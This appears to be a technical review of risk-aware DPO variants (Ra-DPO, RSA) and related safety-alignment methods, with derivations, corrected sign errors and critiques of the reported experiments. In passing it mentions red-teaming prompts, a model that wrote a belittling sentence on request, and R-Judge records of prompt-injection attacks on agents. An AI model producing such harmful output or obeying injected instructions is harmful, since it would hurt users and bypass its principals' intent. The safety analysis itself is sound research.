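Expected utility is a simpler way to express risk aversion. The policy maximises the mean of $u(r)$ with the usual KL penalty, where $u$ is increasing and concave, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. Expected utility is linear in the policy, and the optimum of the penalised objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{u(r)/\beta}$. The closely related entropic risk is, as Nass and colleagues explain, the certainty equivalent of exponential utility, meaning the guaranteed reward that is as good as the gamble. With $u(r)=-e^{-r}$ and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.642, 0.358 and about $5\times10^{-11}$.

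The derivation applies to $u(r)$ as it does to any other reward. A risk-neutral developer and one with exponential utility could therefore give the same prompts to the same annotators and receive the same labels, yet want different policies. No number of additional labels would show which developer is right.

The Bradley-Terry model fixes the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, but the gaps do not determine the curvature of $u$. They measure how consistently annotators choose one text over another. Treating them as utilities assumes that this consistency also measures how much risk of harm people would accept, and the labels cannot test that assumption. If $v=u(r)$ is the true utility, the model $P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(u^{-1}(v_1)-u^{-1}(v_2)\big)$ fits the labels exactly as well as the original one.

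If a developer chooses $u$ in advance, the pair difference becomes $u^{-1}(\beta s(y_w)+b)-u^{-1}(\beta s(y_l)+b)$, where $b=\beta\log Z(x)$ and $Z(x)$ is computed for the new reward. The constant $b$ cancels for all values only if $u$ is a straight line, which means no risk aversion. Changing the reward by hand avoids this problem, for example by using a larger margin when one response is unsafe, as in SafeDPO, but the developer must again choose the size of the change.

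Labels could reveal annotators' attitudes to risk if annotators compared systems instead of texts. Suppose one system always gives the plain answer, and another gives the excellent answer 98 per cent of the time and the harmful one 2 per cent of the time. The second has a higher mean reward, 1.90 against 1, but a lower expected exponential utility, −0.53 against −0.37, so a person's choice between them would provide information about $u$. A DPO training triple contains two finished texts, neither of which involves chance, so the value of $\alpha$, $\kappa$ or $u$ has to come from another source.

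## Ra-DPO: a risk measure at every token

Risk-aware direct preference optimization (Ra-DPO), which Zhang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, applies a risk measure at every token. Applying CVaR or entropic risk once to the whole response doesn't give DPO an exact loss that developers can compute from stored pairs. Ra-DPO avoids this problem because a vocabulary is small enough to sum over, so training software can calculate an average over the next token exactly at every position of a stored response.

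Zhang and colleagues focus on the risk that a model drifts too far from its reference policy. They argue that a model that has drifted far tends to lose some of its ability to reason and make decisions, and that the usual KL penalty may control drift too loosely. Ra-DPO takes most of its structure from token-level DPO (TDPO), which has no risk measure.

### Token-level DPO

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, measured drift separately on the two members of each training pair. On film reviews, standard DPO moved the model away from the reference policy much faster on dispreferred responses than on preferred ones. Their measure is the sequential KL divergence, which compares the two models' full next-token distributions at each position of a stored response and adds up the results:

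$$D_{\mathrm{SeqKL}}(x,y)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

The reference policy comes first here, not second as in the RLHF penalty, so the average is over tokens that the reference policy would choose.

TDPO brings this quantity into the loss through a new objective. Let $s$ be the prompt and the tokens so far. $Q(s,z)$ is the expected reward if the next token is $z$ and the reference policy writes the rest, $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,z)$ over the reference policy's choice of $z$, and the advantage $A(s,z)=Q(s,z)-V(s)$ is what choosing $z$ gains over that average. At each prefix, TDPO maximises

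$$\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi}\big[A(s,z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

and the solution has the same form as in standard DPO:

$$\pi^*(z\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,z)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Inverting this formula expresses $Q$ as $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus $\beta\log Z(s)$. The normalising terms no longer cancel between two responses, because each prefix has its own. But $V(s)$ contains the same term, so it drops out of the advantage:

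$$A(s,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The advantages along a response add up to its reward minus $V(x)$, which is the same for both responses to a prompt. Write $u$ for the margin inside the sigmoid of standard DPO. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{TDPO}_1}=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(u-\delta)\big],\qquad \delta=\beta D_{\mathrm{SeqKL}}(x,y_l)-\beta D_{\mathrm{SeqKL}}(x,y_w).$$

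The implied reward is therefore $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratio and the sequential KL, plus a constant for each prompt.

This loss has an awkward side effect: more drift on the preferred response lowers it. Zeng and colleagues preferred stable training, so they wrote a second version that treats the preferred response's divergence as a fixed number when computing gradients, an operation called stop-gradient (sg). They also gave the correction a weight, written $\lambda$ below and $\alpha$ in the papers:

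$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{TDPO}_2}=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\Big(u-\lambda\big[\beta D_{\mathrm{SeqKL}}(x,y_l)-\mathrm{sg}\big(\beta D_{\mathrm{SeqKL}}(x,y_w)\big)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Neither change follows from the token-level objective. TDPO$_2$ is best understood as standard DPO with a penalty on drift after dispreferred prefixes.

On the film reviews, both versions reached a higher reward than standard DPO for the same divergence, although weights of 1 and above made the reward hard to improve. Zeng and colleagues then set $\lambda=0.5$ and trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations with preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. TDPO$_2$ scored 67.3 per cent on their accuracy measure, against 59.4 for standard DPO, and its responses were more varied. However, *TGDPO* (2025), which proposes a rival token-level method,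 reports that TDPO scored very close to standard DPO in a re-test on three benchmarks of general response quality.

### The risk-aware equations and losses

Ra-DPO adds a risk measure $\Phi^\mu$, where $\mu$ sets the degree of caution. Zhang and colleagues start from a nested form of the Bellman equations, which define the value of a prefix through the values of the prefixes that can follow it:

$$Q_\pi(s,z)=R(s,z)+\Phi^\mu\big(V_\pi(s,z)\big),\qquad V_\pi(s)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi}\big[Q_\pi(s,z)\big].$$

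$R(s,z)$ is the reward for a single token, which preference data do not include because annotators judge finished responses. Ra-DPO therefore follows Zhao and colleagues in treating the possible responses as a tree in which every prefix is a separate node. The reward for the whole response is then given at the end of its branch. The new values, $\tilde Q$ and $\tilde V$, differ from the old ones only by the reward already collected, and the old and new values are equal at the prompt.

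The risk-aware advantage subtracts a risk-adjusted baseline:

$$\tilde A_\pi(s,z)=\tilde Q_\pi(s,z)-\Phi^\mu\big(\tilde V_\pi(s)\big).$$

Putting $\tilde A$ into the TDPO objective gives the same optimum as before, with $\tilde Q$ in place of $Q$. Following the earlier derivation, Zhang and colleagues arrive at the sequential risk ratio, which takes the place of the sequential KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{SeqRR}}(x,y)=\sum_t \Phi^\mu_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\Big(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big).$$

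If $\Phi^\mu$ is the ordinary mean, this is exactly the sequential KL. The two losses are those of TDPO with the new term:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Ra\text{-}DPO}_1}=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\Big(u-\big[\beta D_{\mathrm{SeqRR}}(x,y_l)-\beta D_{\mathrm{SeqRR}}(x,y_w)\big]\Big)\Big],$$

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Ra\text{-}DPO}_2}=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\Big(u-\lambda\big[\beta D_{\mathrm{SeqRR}}(x,y_l)-\mathrm{sg}\big(\beta D_{\mathrm{SeqRR}}(x,y_w)\big)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

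The paper gives the gradient of the first loss with the weight $-u+\delta$ on each pair, where $\delta$ is now the difference in risk ratios. The correct weight is $\sigma(-u+\delta)$, as in the TDPO paper. The misprint matters to anyone who codes the gradient by hand. If the model already orders a pair correctly by a margin of 3, the correct weight is 0.05, but the printed weight is −3, which would push the model towards the dispreferred response. Training software normally derives gradients from the loss, so the misprint probably didn't affect the experiments.

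### Where the risk enters

In text generation, the next prefix is fixed once the model has chosen a token. $V_\pi(s,z)$ in the Bellman equations is therefore a single number, and the risk measure of a fixed number is the number itself. The only random event is the draw of the next token, and the second equation takes an ordinary average over it, so the equations as printed describe expected reward. The baseline $\Phi^\mu(\tilde V_\pi(s))$ is also the risk measure of a constant. Under these definitions, the sequential risk ratio reduces to the sequential KL, and Ra-DPO$_1$ would be the same method as TDPO$_1$.

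The risk aversion comes in during the proof of the loss. There, Zhang and colleagues replace $\Phi^\mu(\tilde V(s))$ with $\Phi^\mu(\tilde Q(s,z))$ and let $z$ be a random token from the reference policy. This step contradicts their definition of $\tilde V$ as an average, but a small change to the definition makes it valid. Let the value of a prefix be the risk measure over the next token,

$$\tilde V(s)=\Phi^\mu_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(\tilde Q(s,z)\big),\qquad \tilde Q(s,z)=\tilde V(s,z).$$

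The advantages still add up to the reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, because the intermediate values cancel regardless of what they are. With CVaR, every reward has an optimal policy of the required form, and every policy that gives all tokens positive probability is optimal for some reward. A nested measure applied in this way therefore allows the inversion that static CVaR rules out.

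The two-token example shows what the repaired objective would do. Let the reference policy be the original F, in which half of the doubtful openings end in harm, and set $\beta=5$ and $\alpha=0.2$. The optimum of standard DPO reduces the frequency of harm from 10 per cent to 1.5 per cent, that of TDPO to 1.0 per cent, and that of the repaired Ra-DPO to 0.4 per cent. After a doubtful opening, all three end in harm 12 per cent of the time, but they differ in how often they write that opening. Standard DPO values the opening on the assumption that the trained model will avoid harm later, TDPO values it by what the reference policy would write on average, and the repaired method values it by the worst fifth of what the reference policy would write.

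Risk aversion never applies to the last token, since no uncertainty remains after it. If responses were one token long, the optimal policy would be the standard DPO policy for every value of $\mu$. The risk measure also covers the reference policy's continuations, which may be quite different from the trained model's. In long responses, nested CVaR compounds, so most openings would be worth little more than the worst text that the reference policy might write after them. The measure would then hardly distinguish a safe opening from a dangerous one.

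Repairing the definition also makes one of the method's theorems false. Zhang and colleagues state that if a new policy's average advantage is non-negative at every prefix, its risk-aware value is at least as high as the old policy's. This is true for the equations as printed, where value means expected reward. For a counterexample under the repaired definition, suppose that responses are one token long and the old policy always gives a plain answer worth 1. A new policy gives an excellent answer worth 2 in 90 per cent of cases and a harmful one worth −3 in the rest. Its average advantage is $1.5-1=0.5$, yet CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ falls from 1 to −3.

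### A minus sign and two tails

With the repaired definition, the derivation gives the term $-\Phi^\mu(\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}))$ at each position. The paper moves the minus sign inside and writes $\Phi^\mu(\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi^*))$. The two are equal when $\Phi^\mu$ is an average, but not when it is CVaR. If CVaR is the mean of the lowest values, the correct term averages over the tokens whose probability the model has cut most, while the printed term averages over those whose probability it has raised most.

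For example, the reference policy might give the three possible tokens at a position probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while the trained model gives them 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. The log-ratios of reference to model probability are then −0.18, 0.03 and 2.30. Their average under the reference policy, which is the KL divergence, is 0.15. The third token has lost nine tenths of its probability, but its log-ratio has a weight of only 0.1 in this average. The worst 10 per cent consists of that token alone, so the average over it is 2.30.

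| Penalty at this position | Tokens that dominate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, as in TDPO | None in particular | 0.15 |
| CVaR over 10 per cent, correct sign | Most suppressed | 2.30 |
| CVaR over 10 per cent, sign moved inside | Most boosted | −0.18 |
| Entropic, $\mu=5$, correct sign | Most suppressed | 1.84 |
| Entropic, $\mu=5$, appendix formula in the printed loss | Most boosted | 0.09 |

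The paper does not make clear which tail its experiments used. Its main text requires a concave risk measure, which for CVaR means the lower tail, but later calls CVaR convex. Its appendix gives the CVaR formula for costs, which averages the upper tail. If the training code follows the appendix, the cost convention cancels the sign error, and the CVaR loss correctly penalises the most suppressed tokens. The appendix formula for entropic risk does not cancel the error. It mainly penalises boosted tokens when used in the printed loss, so the two variants of Ra-DPO would penalise opposite kinds of drift.

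In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues report less drift than with TDPO, which hints that the CVaR variant uses the upper tail. With the lower tail, the policy could reduce the penalty in Ra-DPO$_2$ by boosting favoured tokens even further, which would increase drift. If so, their settings of $\mu$, from 0.95 to 0.99, would correspond to $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.01.

For entropic risk, the penalty with the correct sign at each position is the Rényi divergence of order $\mu+1$ of the reference policy from the trained model. The derivation also moves $\beta$ outside the risk measure, which is valid for CVaR but changes the parameter of entropic risk. With $\beta=0.1$, as in the experiments, $\mu=5$ in the loss corresponds to $\kappa=50$ on the reward scale.

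### Can the penalty protect harmful tokens?

A penalty on suppressed tokens is meant to preserve the reference policy's language skills. However, it applies after dispreferred prefixes, which in safety data are often the openings of harmful responses. The most suppressed token after such a prefix may be one that the developer wants suppressed.

Suppose the third token in the example is harmful and is the next token of the dispreferred response. The standard DPO margin pushes its log-probability down with strength $\beta$. In TDPO$_2$ with $\lambda=0.5$, the KL penalty cancels about 5 per cent of this push. In Ra-DPO$_2$ with the same $\lambda$ and the upper tail, the penalty at this position consists entirely of the harmful token's log-ratio, so it cancels 50 per cent. With $\lambda=0.9$, the largest weight that Zhang and colleagues tried, it cancels 90 per cent. The cancellation is this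 large only if the token is the most suppressed one and the reference policy gives it a probability of at least $\alpha$. For a rarer token, the effect shrinks in proportion to that probability.

An opposing effect can occur if the risk ratio is larger for the dispreferred response than for the preferred one, because the penalty then lowers the margin. The pair keeps a higher weight in training for longer, and the harmful token's probability must fall further to reach any given margin. With unlimited training, the penalised loss could therefore suppress the token more. If the two responses are identical up to the harmful token, this effect does not arise at that token, because the penalty there is the same for both responses and leaves the margin unchanged. The penalty still weakens the push against the token, because only the dispreferred response's term contributes to the gradient. The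 weaker push matters most early in training, when the margin is close to zero under either loss and pairs have nearly the same weight. Over a short training run, the penalty will therefore probably slow the removal of harmful tokens.

Most positions in a dispreferred response hold ordinary words. The same resistance is useful there because it keeps the model from unlearning normal language that happened to appear in a bad answer. The method treats both cases the same way because its only standard is the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues accept that this policy may not be safe or correct, but they defend staying near it, arguing that a safe but incoherent response has little practical value.

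### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested Ra-DPO on IMDb film reviews, Anthropic HH and AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. On the first two, they tracked sequential KL and reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implied reward. The plots compare Ra-DPO only with TDPO; standard DPO appears only in the AlpacaEval results.

For the film reviews, they trained the 2019 model GPT-2 Large using Ra-DPO$_1$ with CVaR. Ra-DPO$_1$ led to less drift than TDPO and similar or better reward accuracy. On Anthropic HH, they used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses to make the reference policy, then trained it using Ra-DPO$_2$ with both risk measures and with $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.9. They report that Ra-DPO$_2$ almost always had higher accuracy and less drift than TDPO$_2$. The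 difference in drift was clearest at small values of $\lambda$.

The lower drift is partly due to a larger penalty. In the three-token example, the CVaR penalty is 15 times as large as the KL penalty, so the same $\lambda$ restrains the model much more strongly. A developer could also reduce drift under TDPO by raising $\lambda$. Zeng and colleagues compared reward at equal drift on the film reviews. Comparing accuracy the same way would separate the benefit of focusing on the tail from the benefit of a stronger penalty.

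The gain in accuracy is small and uncertain. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the accuracies plotted across values of $\lambda$ fall between about 53 and 59 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Zhang and colleagues repeated this model's training with three random seeds at $\lambda=0.5$. They report that the CVaR version, and the entropic version at $\mu=5$, had accuracy comparable to the baseline's, greater stability and consistently low drift. The repeated runs support the claim about drift better than the claim about accuracy.

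In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. Zhang and colleagues used models trained on Anthropic HH:

| Method | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 51.1 ± 1.9 | 44.7 ± 0.4 |
| TDPO$_1$ | 51.9 ± 1.8 | 53.0 ± 0.6 |
| TDPO$_2$ | 52.2 ± 1.6 | 52.2 ± 0.5 |
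| Ra-DPO$_1$ | 53.5 ± 1.8 | 53.9 ± 0.5 |
| Ra-DPO$_2$ | 52.1 ± 1.8 | 55.7 ± 0.5 |

Ra-DPO$_2$ leads standard DPO by 1 point before the length correction, which is within the margin of error, and by 11 points after it. Zhang and colleagues note that standard DPO is more prone to long responses, so most of the 11-point gap seems to come from length. Ra-DPO$_2$ and TDPO$_2$ are level before the correction, and Ra-DPO$_2$ leads by 3.5 points after it.

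It is unclear which model was the judge. The table's caption names gpt4_1106_preview, a version of GPT-4, as the opponent. The text describes the win rates as "evaluated based on" a 12-billion-parameter OpenAssistant chat model built on Pythia. Zeng and colleagues use the same phrase for GPT-4 where it appears to be the judge, so the OpenAssistant model was probably the judge here. If so, a weak judge preferred the answers of very small models to those of GPT-4 more than half the time, and its verdicts are poor evidence of quality. If GPT-4 was the judge and the OpenAssistant model the opponent, the win rates would be more plausible, but the opponent would be much weaker than the caption states. Either way, the win rates are useful only for comparing the methods with one another.

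None of these tests measured how often a model produced harmful responses or how bad the worst ones were. Anthropic HH contains safety comparisons, but reward accuracy counts a mildly rude answer and a dangerous one equally, and drift can fall even if the model keeps the reference policy's harmful responses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content or detecting toxicity, because they designed it to limit the damage from drift. For safety, they recommend combining risk measures with methods that model harm separately.

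## Risk-aware stepwise alignment: adding a cost for harm

Ra-DPO measures drift but not harm. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, extends it to treat helpfulness and harm as separate quantities. The new method, risk-aware stepwise alignment (RSA), trains a model first to be helpful and then to be safe, with a risk measure at every token in both steps. The two-step structure comes from SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimization), an earlier method without risk measures.

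### A limit on average harm

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, give each response a reward $r$ for helpfulness and a safety score $g$, which is higher for safer responses. SACPO maximises the usual RLHF objective subject to a minimum level of average safety:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi[g]\ge b .$$

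Under mild conditions, there is a number $\nu\ge0$ for which this problem has the same solution as maximising the mean of $r+\nu g$ with the same KL penalty. This number, the Lagrange multiplier (λ in the papers), acts as a price on harm. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r+\nu g)/\beta}$. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, this equals

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Y(x)}\,\pi_r(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\nu}{\beta}\,g(x,y)\Big),$$

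where $\pi_r$ is the optimum for reward alone and $Y(x)$ is a normalising constant. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, then use the result as the reference policy for a second round of training on safety. The second round uses the standard DPO loss with $\pi_r$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $\beta/\nu$ in place of $\beta$, and the safer response of each pair as the preferred one. In theory, the order of the two rounds makes no difference.

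Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the reference policy is equally likely to comply, refuse or offer a safe alternative. Let the rewards be 3, 0 and 1.5, the safety scores −4, 1 and 1, and $\beta=\nu=1$. Training for reward alone gives probabilities of 0.79, 0.04 and 0.18. The safety step changes them to 0.02, 0.18 and 0.80. Training on the rewards and safety scores together would give exactly the same result.

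The average safety score is now 0.88. If the developer had only required the average to be at least 0, the model could have complied with the dangerous request 20 per cent of the time, because four safe answers offset one harmful one. The average also covers different prompts, so very safe behaviour on most topics can offset dangerous behaviour on one.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) also limits the average cost of harm. Its method, C-DPO, fits separate reward and cost models, relabels the training pairs according to $r-\nu c$, where $c$ is the cost of harm, and adjusts $\nu$ between rounds of DPO. Liu, Zheng and Sun set the limit at 0, above which the cost model classifies a response as unsafe. The version they judged best had a mean cost of −0.58 with a spread of 16.70, while standard DPO trained for helpfulness had a mean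 cost of 12.45. If the costs roughly follow a normal distribution, nearly half of that version's responses still had costs above 0.

### SACPO in practice

Nobody knows the right value of $\nu$ in advance, and estimates of a language model's safety are too noisy for adjusting it reliably during training. The practical version, P-SACPO, therefore runs the safety step with a deliberately large $\nu$, then averages the resulting model's weights with those of the helpful model.

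Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model. The comparison also included Safe RLHF, an earlier method that fits reward and cost models and then uses reinforcement learning.

| Training | Helpfulness win rate (%) | Harmlessness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, helpfulness labels | 79.2 | 49.0 |
| Standard DPO, safety labels | 60.5 | 81.1 |
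| SACPO, $\beta/\nu=0.025$ | 68.5 | 80.5 |
| P-SACPO, three quarters safety model | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Safe RLHF, first version | 59.6 | 69.2 |

At this setting, standard DPO on the safety labels alone was about as harmless as SACPO, but SACPO's extra step made the model more helpful.

In a follow-up study, *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) tested SACPO and Safe RLHF models on 4,488 red-teaming prompts, designed to provoke harmful answers and spread evenly over 66 categories. The models were safer overall, but the earlier averages had hidden failures in particular categories, most of all adult content. Only the second version of Safe RLHF was safe enough in every category, and it was less helpful than the model before alignment. Tran and colleagues also criticise comparisons with a weak model, because a model can win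 them and still be unsafe.

### What RSA changes

RSA replaces the whole-response scores with token-level values. At each prefix $s$, $Q^r(s,z)$ is the risk-adjusted reward expected after choosing token $z$, and $Q^c(s,z)$ is the corresponding cost. The helpfulness step has the same optimum as Ra-DPO, $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{Q^r/\beta}$. The safety step uses the Ra-DPO$_2$ loss with $\pi_r$ as the reference policy, both in the DPO margin and in the sequential risk ratio. If the weight $\lambda$ on the risk term is zero, the safety step is the same as SACPO's.

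Zhang and colleagues also define an averaged version, RSA(P). Setting its mixing weight $q$ to 0.75 puts 75% of the weight on the helpful model, whereas the same setting in P-SACPO puts 75% on the safety model. The risk analysis does not cover the averaged model. Averaging two models' parameters is different from choosing between the models at random, and a low rate of harm in one of them does not bound the averaged model's rate.

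Working token by token also loses a theoretical property of SACPO, that the order of the helpfulness and safety steps doesn't affect the final policy. The cost of a prefix depends on which model generates the rest of the response. The derivation of the loss uses the helpful model's continuations if safety comes second and the original model's if safety comes first, so the two orders lead to different policies in general.

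### The sign of the cost

The objective in Zhang and colleagues subtracts the cost, multiplied by $\nu$, from the reward. Their bound on the cost includes a KL term of its own, which increases the total KL penalty by a factor of $1+\nu$. The solution in their proof is

$$\pi^*(z\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q^r(s,z)-\nu\,Q^c(s,z)}{(1+\nu)\beta}\Big).$$

The next lines separate out the helpful model $\pi_r$, and the minus sign disappears. The printed theorem reads

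$$\pi^*(z\mid s)=\frac{1}{Y(s)}\,\pi_r(z\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(+\frac{Q^c(s,z)}{\beta'}\Big),\qquad \beta'=\frac{(1+\nu)\beta}{\nu}.$$

As written, the formula makes tokens with higher costs more likely. Suppose the helpful model chooses a harmless token with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.1, their costs are 0 and 1, and $\beta'=0.5$. The formula raises the harmful token's probability to 45 per cent, whereas with the minus sign it would fall to 1.5 per cent.

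The printed policy makes sense if $c$ is a safety score and $y_w$ is the safer response. This reading fits the paper's appendix, where the probability that $y_w$ wins rises with $c(x,y_w)$. The theorem then has the same form as SACPO's, but the objective should add $c$, and the upper limit on $c$ should be a lower limit.

Alternatively, $c$ can remain a cost if the minus sign is restored. For CVaR, this gives the same loss, again with the safer response as $y_w$. It also settles which tail CVaR should average over, which Ra-DPO left open. The worst outcomes are now those with the highest cost, so CVaR uses the upper tail, and the sequential risk ratio correctly selects the tokens whose probability the model has reduced most.

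Safe RLHF labels the more harmful response in a cost pair as the "winner", as Liu and colleagues explain. Training with RSA's loss on those labels would make the model favor more harmful responses. The RSA experiments almost certainly used the safer response as the winner, since the training code is based on SACPO's and the models reportedly became safer.

The separation also requires a helpful model trained with a KL weight of $(1+\nu)\beta$, but the helpfulness step uses $\beta$. If a developer combined the two steps as printed, a point of cost would count only $\nu/(1+\nu)$ times as much as a point of reward, instead of $\nu$ times. At $\nu=4$, the weight would be 0.8 instead of 4, and no value of $\nu$ could raise it to 1. Zhang and colleagues vary $\beta'$ directly in their experiments, so this limit need not apply to their trained models.

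### Does the risk term measure harm?

RSA's equations for cost have the same flaw as Ra-DPO's equations for reward, so RSA limits expected cost, as SACPO does. The same repair would make RSA averse to harm, because a prefix would have a high cost whenever the worst of its likely continuations were harmful.

The risk term in the training loss, however, contains only the log-ratio of $\pi_r$ to the trained model. At the exact optimum of the corrected objective, this log-ratio equals the token's cost divided by $\beta'$, plus a constant for each prefix. The model has then suppressed the highest-cost tokens most, so the tail of the log-ratio corresponds to the tail of the cost. This correspondence need not hold earlier in training. At the start of the safety step, the trained model equals $\pi_r$, so the risk term is zero however dangerous the possible continuations are.

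All the information about harm therefore comes from the pairwise safety labels, which indicate little about how severe a harm is. The risk measure cannot add that detail because it works on the two models' probabilities.

As in Ra-DPO, the penalty may even preserve the harmful tokens that training is supposed to remove. It also keeps the model close to $\pi_r$, which has been trained for helpfulness but not yet for safety. When Wachi and colleagues repeated SACPO with Llama 2 and Pythia models, the helpfulness step made both much more harmful. In such cases, RSA would keep the model close to a policy that is more harmful than the one before helpfulness training.

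### Experiments on generated text

Zhang and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 27,000 training pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Tran and colleagues ran an automatic safety classifier on the data and found doubtful safety labels in 577 pairs, about 2 per cent, where the classifier rated the response labelled safer as considerably less safe than the other. Removing these pairs made the trained model significantly safer at the same settings but did not improve the trade-off with helpfulness.

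The language model DeepSeek-R1 judged responses to 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 red-teaming prompts for safety. Zhang and colleagues report that RSA combined helpfulness and harmlessness better than SACPO, Safe RLHF and Ra-DPO. The comparison with SACPO is the best test of risk aversion, because both methods train in two steps on both sets of labels. Ra-DPO optimises a single measure, so RSA's lead over it may come from the additional labels.

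Part of RSA's lead over SACPO may come from more fluent answers. Several of the P-SACPO answers printed in the paper repeat the same sentences or wander into unrelated exercises, and the RSA answers mostly avoid this. Tran and colleagues found that too small a KL penalty combined with too much training can corrupt SACPO's output. A penalty on drift would plausibly help with this, but that benefit is separate from preventing rare harm.

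To assess rare harm, Zhang and colleagues use box plots of harmlessness scores for eight types of harm, including crime, privacy and physical harm. RSA's scores have competitive averages and a narrower spread than the other methods'. The researchers interpret this as suppression of rare but severe harm.

Narrower boxes do not establish this, because a box covers only the middle half of the scores and the worst responses lie outside it. A model that scores 8 on nine prompts and 0 on the tenth has a box with no width, while a model with scores spread from 5 to 10 has a wider box but no response nearly as bad. The 83 prompts are also divided among eight types of harm, so each plot covers only about ten prompts on average, too few to estimate the worst 1 or 5 per cent.

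The scores may also mix safety with helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues say they follow SACPO's evaluation protocol, in which the judge is supposed to give safe responses more than 5 out of 10 and expect them to add helpful information. Differences between scores of 6 and 10 could therefore have little to do with harm. Counting the responses that score below 5, or averaging the lowest scores over many samples, would test the claim more directly.

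RSA(P) clearly failed in at least one of the printed answers. When asked for a sentence that subtly belittles someone's intelligence, it wrote one and explained how it worked before warning that such comments are hurtful. SACPO without weight averaging declined the same request.

Zhang and colleagues also plot the models' outputs in two dimensions, where RSA's answers to harmful and harmless prompts separate more cleanly. This shows that the model responds differently to the two kinds of prompt, but not that its answers are safe, since a model that gave detailed criminal advice whenever asked could produce the same separation.

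### What R-Judge measures

The last experiment uses R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour by others, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a test of whether a model stays safe over long conversations. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) collected 569 records of AI agents carrying out tasks for users, such as managing email or controlling household devices. The tested model reads a record and decides whether the agent acted safely. *StepGuard* (2026) uses the same benchmark to evaluate guard models, which detect such risks.

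RSA's results cover records of injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The percentages are consistent with testing on the benchmark's 414 such records, 200 unsafe and 214 safe. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe records that it labels safe. F1 combines recall with the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. All the trained models in the table start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

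| Model or rule | F1 (%) | Recall (%) | Specificity (%) | Mean of recall and specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 56.0 | 64.0 | 39.7 | 51.9 |
| Ra-DPO, entropic | 59.0 | 71.5 | 34.1 | 52.8 |
| Ra-DPO, CVaR | 60.3 | 72.5 | 36.5 | 54.5 |
| SACPO | 62.5 | 83.0 | 22.9 | 53.0 |
| RSA, entropic | 68.7 | 91.0 | 30.8 | 60.9 |
| RSA, CVaR | 68.8 | 81.0 | 49.1 | 65.0 |
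| Always answering "unsafe" | 65.1 | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Untrained Llama, tested by Yuan and colleagues | 65.7 | 66.5 | 66.4 | 66.4 |

RSA with CVaR is clearly better than SACPO at this task because it catches almost as many unsafe records and raises far fewer false alarms. But the task measures detection, so the table doesn't measure the tail of the model's own outputs. A model can recognise an agent's mistake and still write something dangerous when asked. The table also omits standard DPO.

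F1 makes the results look stronger than they are. Labeling every record unsafe scores 65.1, which is higher than SACPO and both versions of Ra-DPO, and less than 4 points below RSA.

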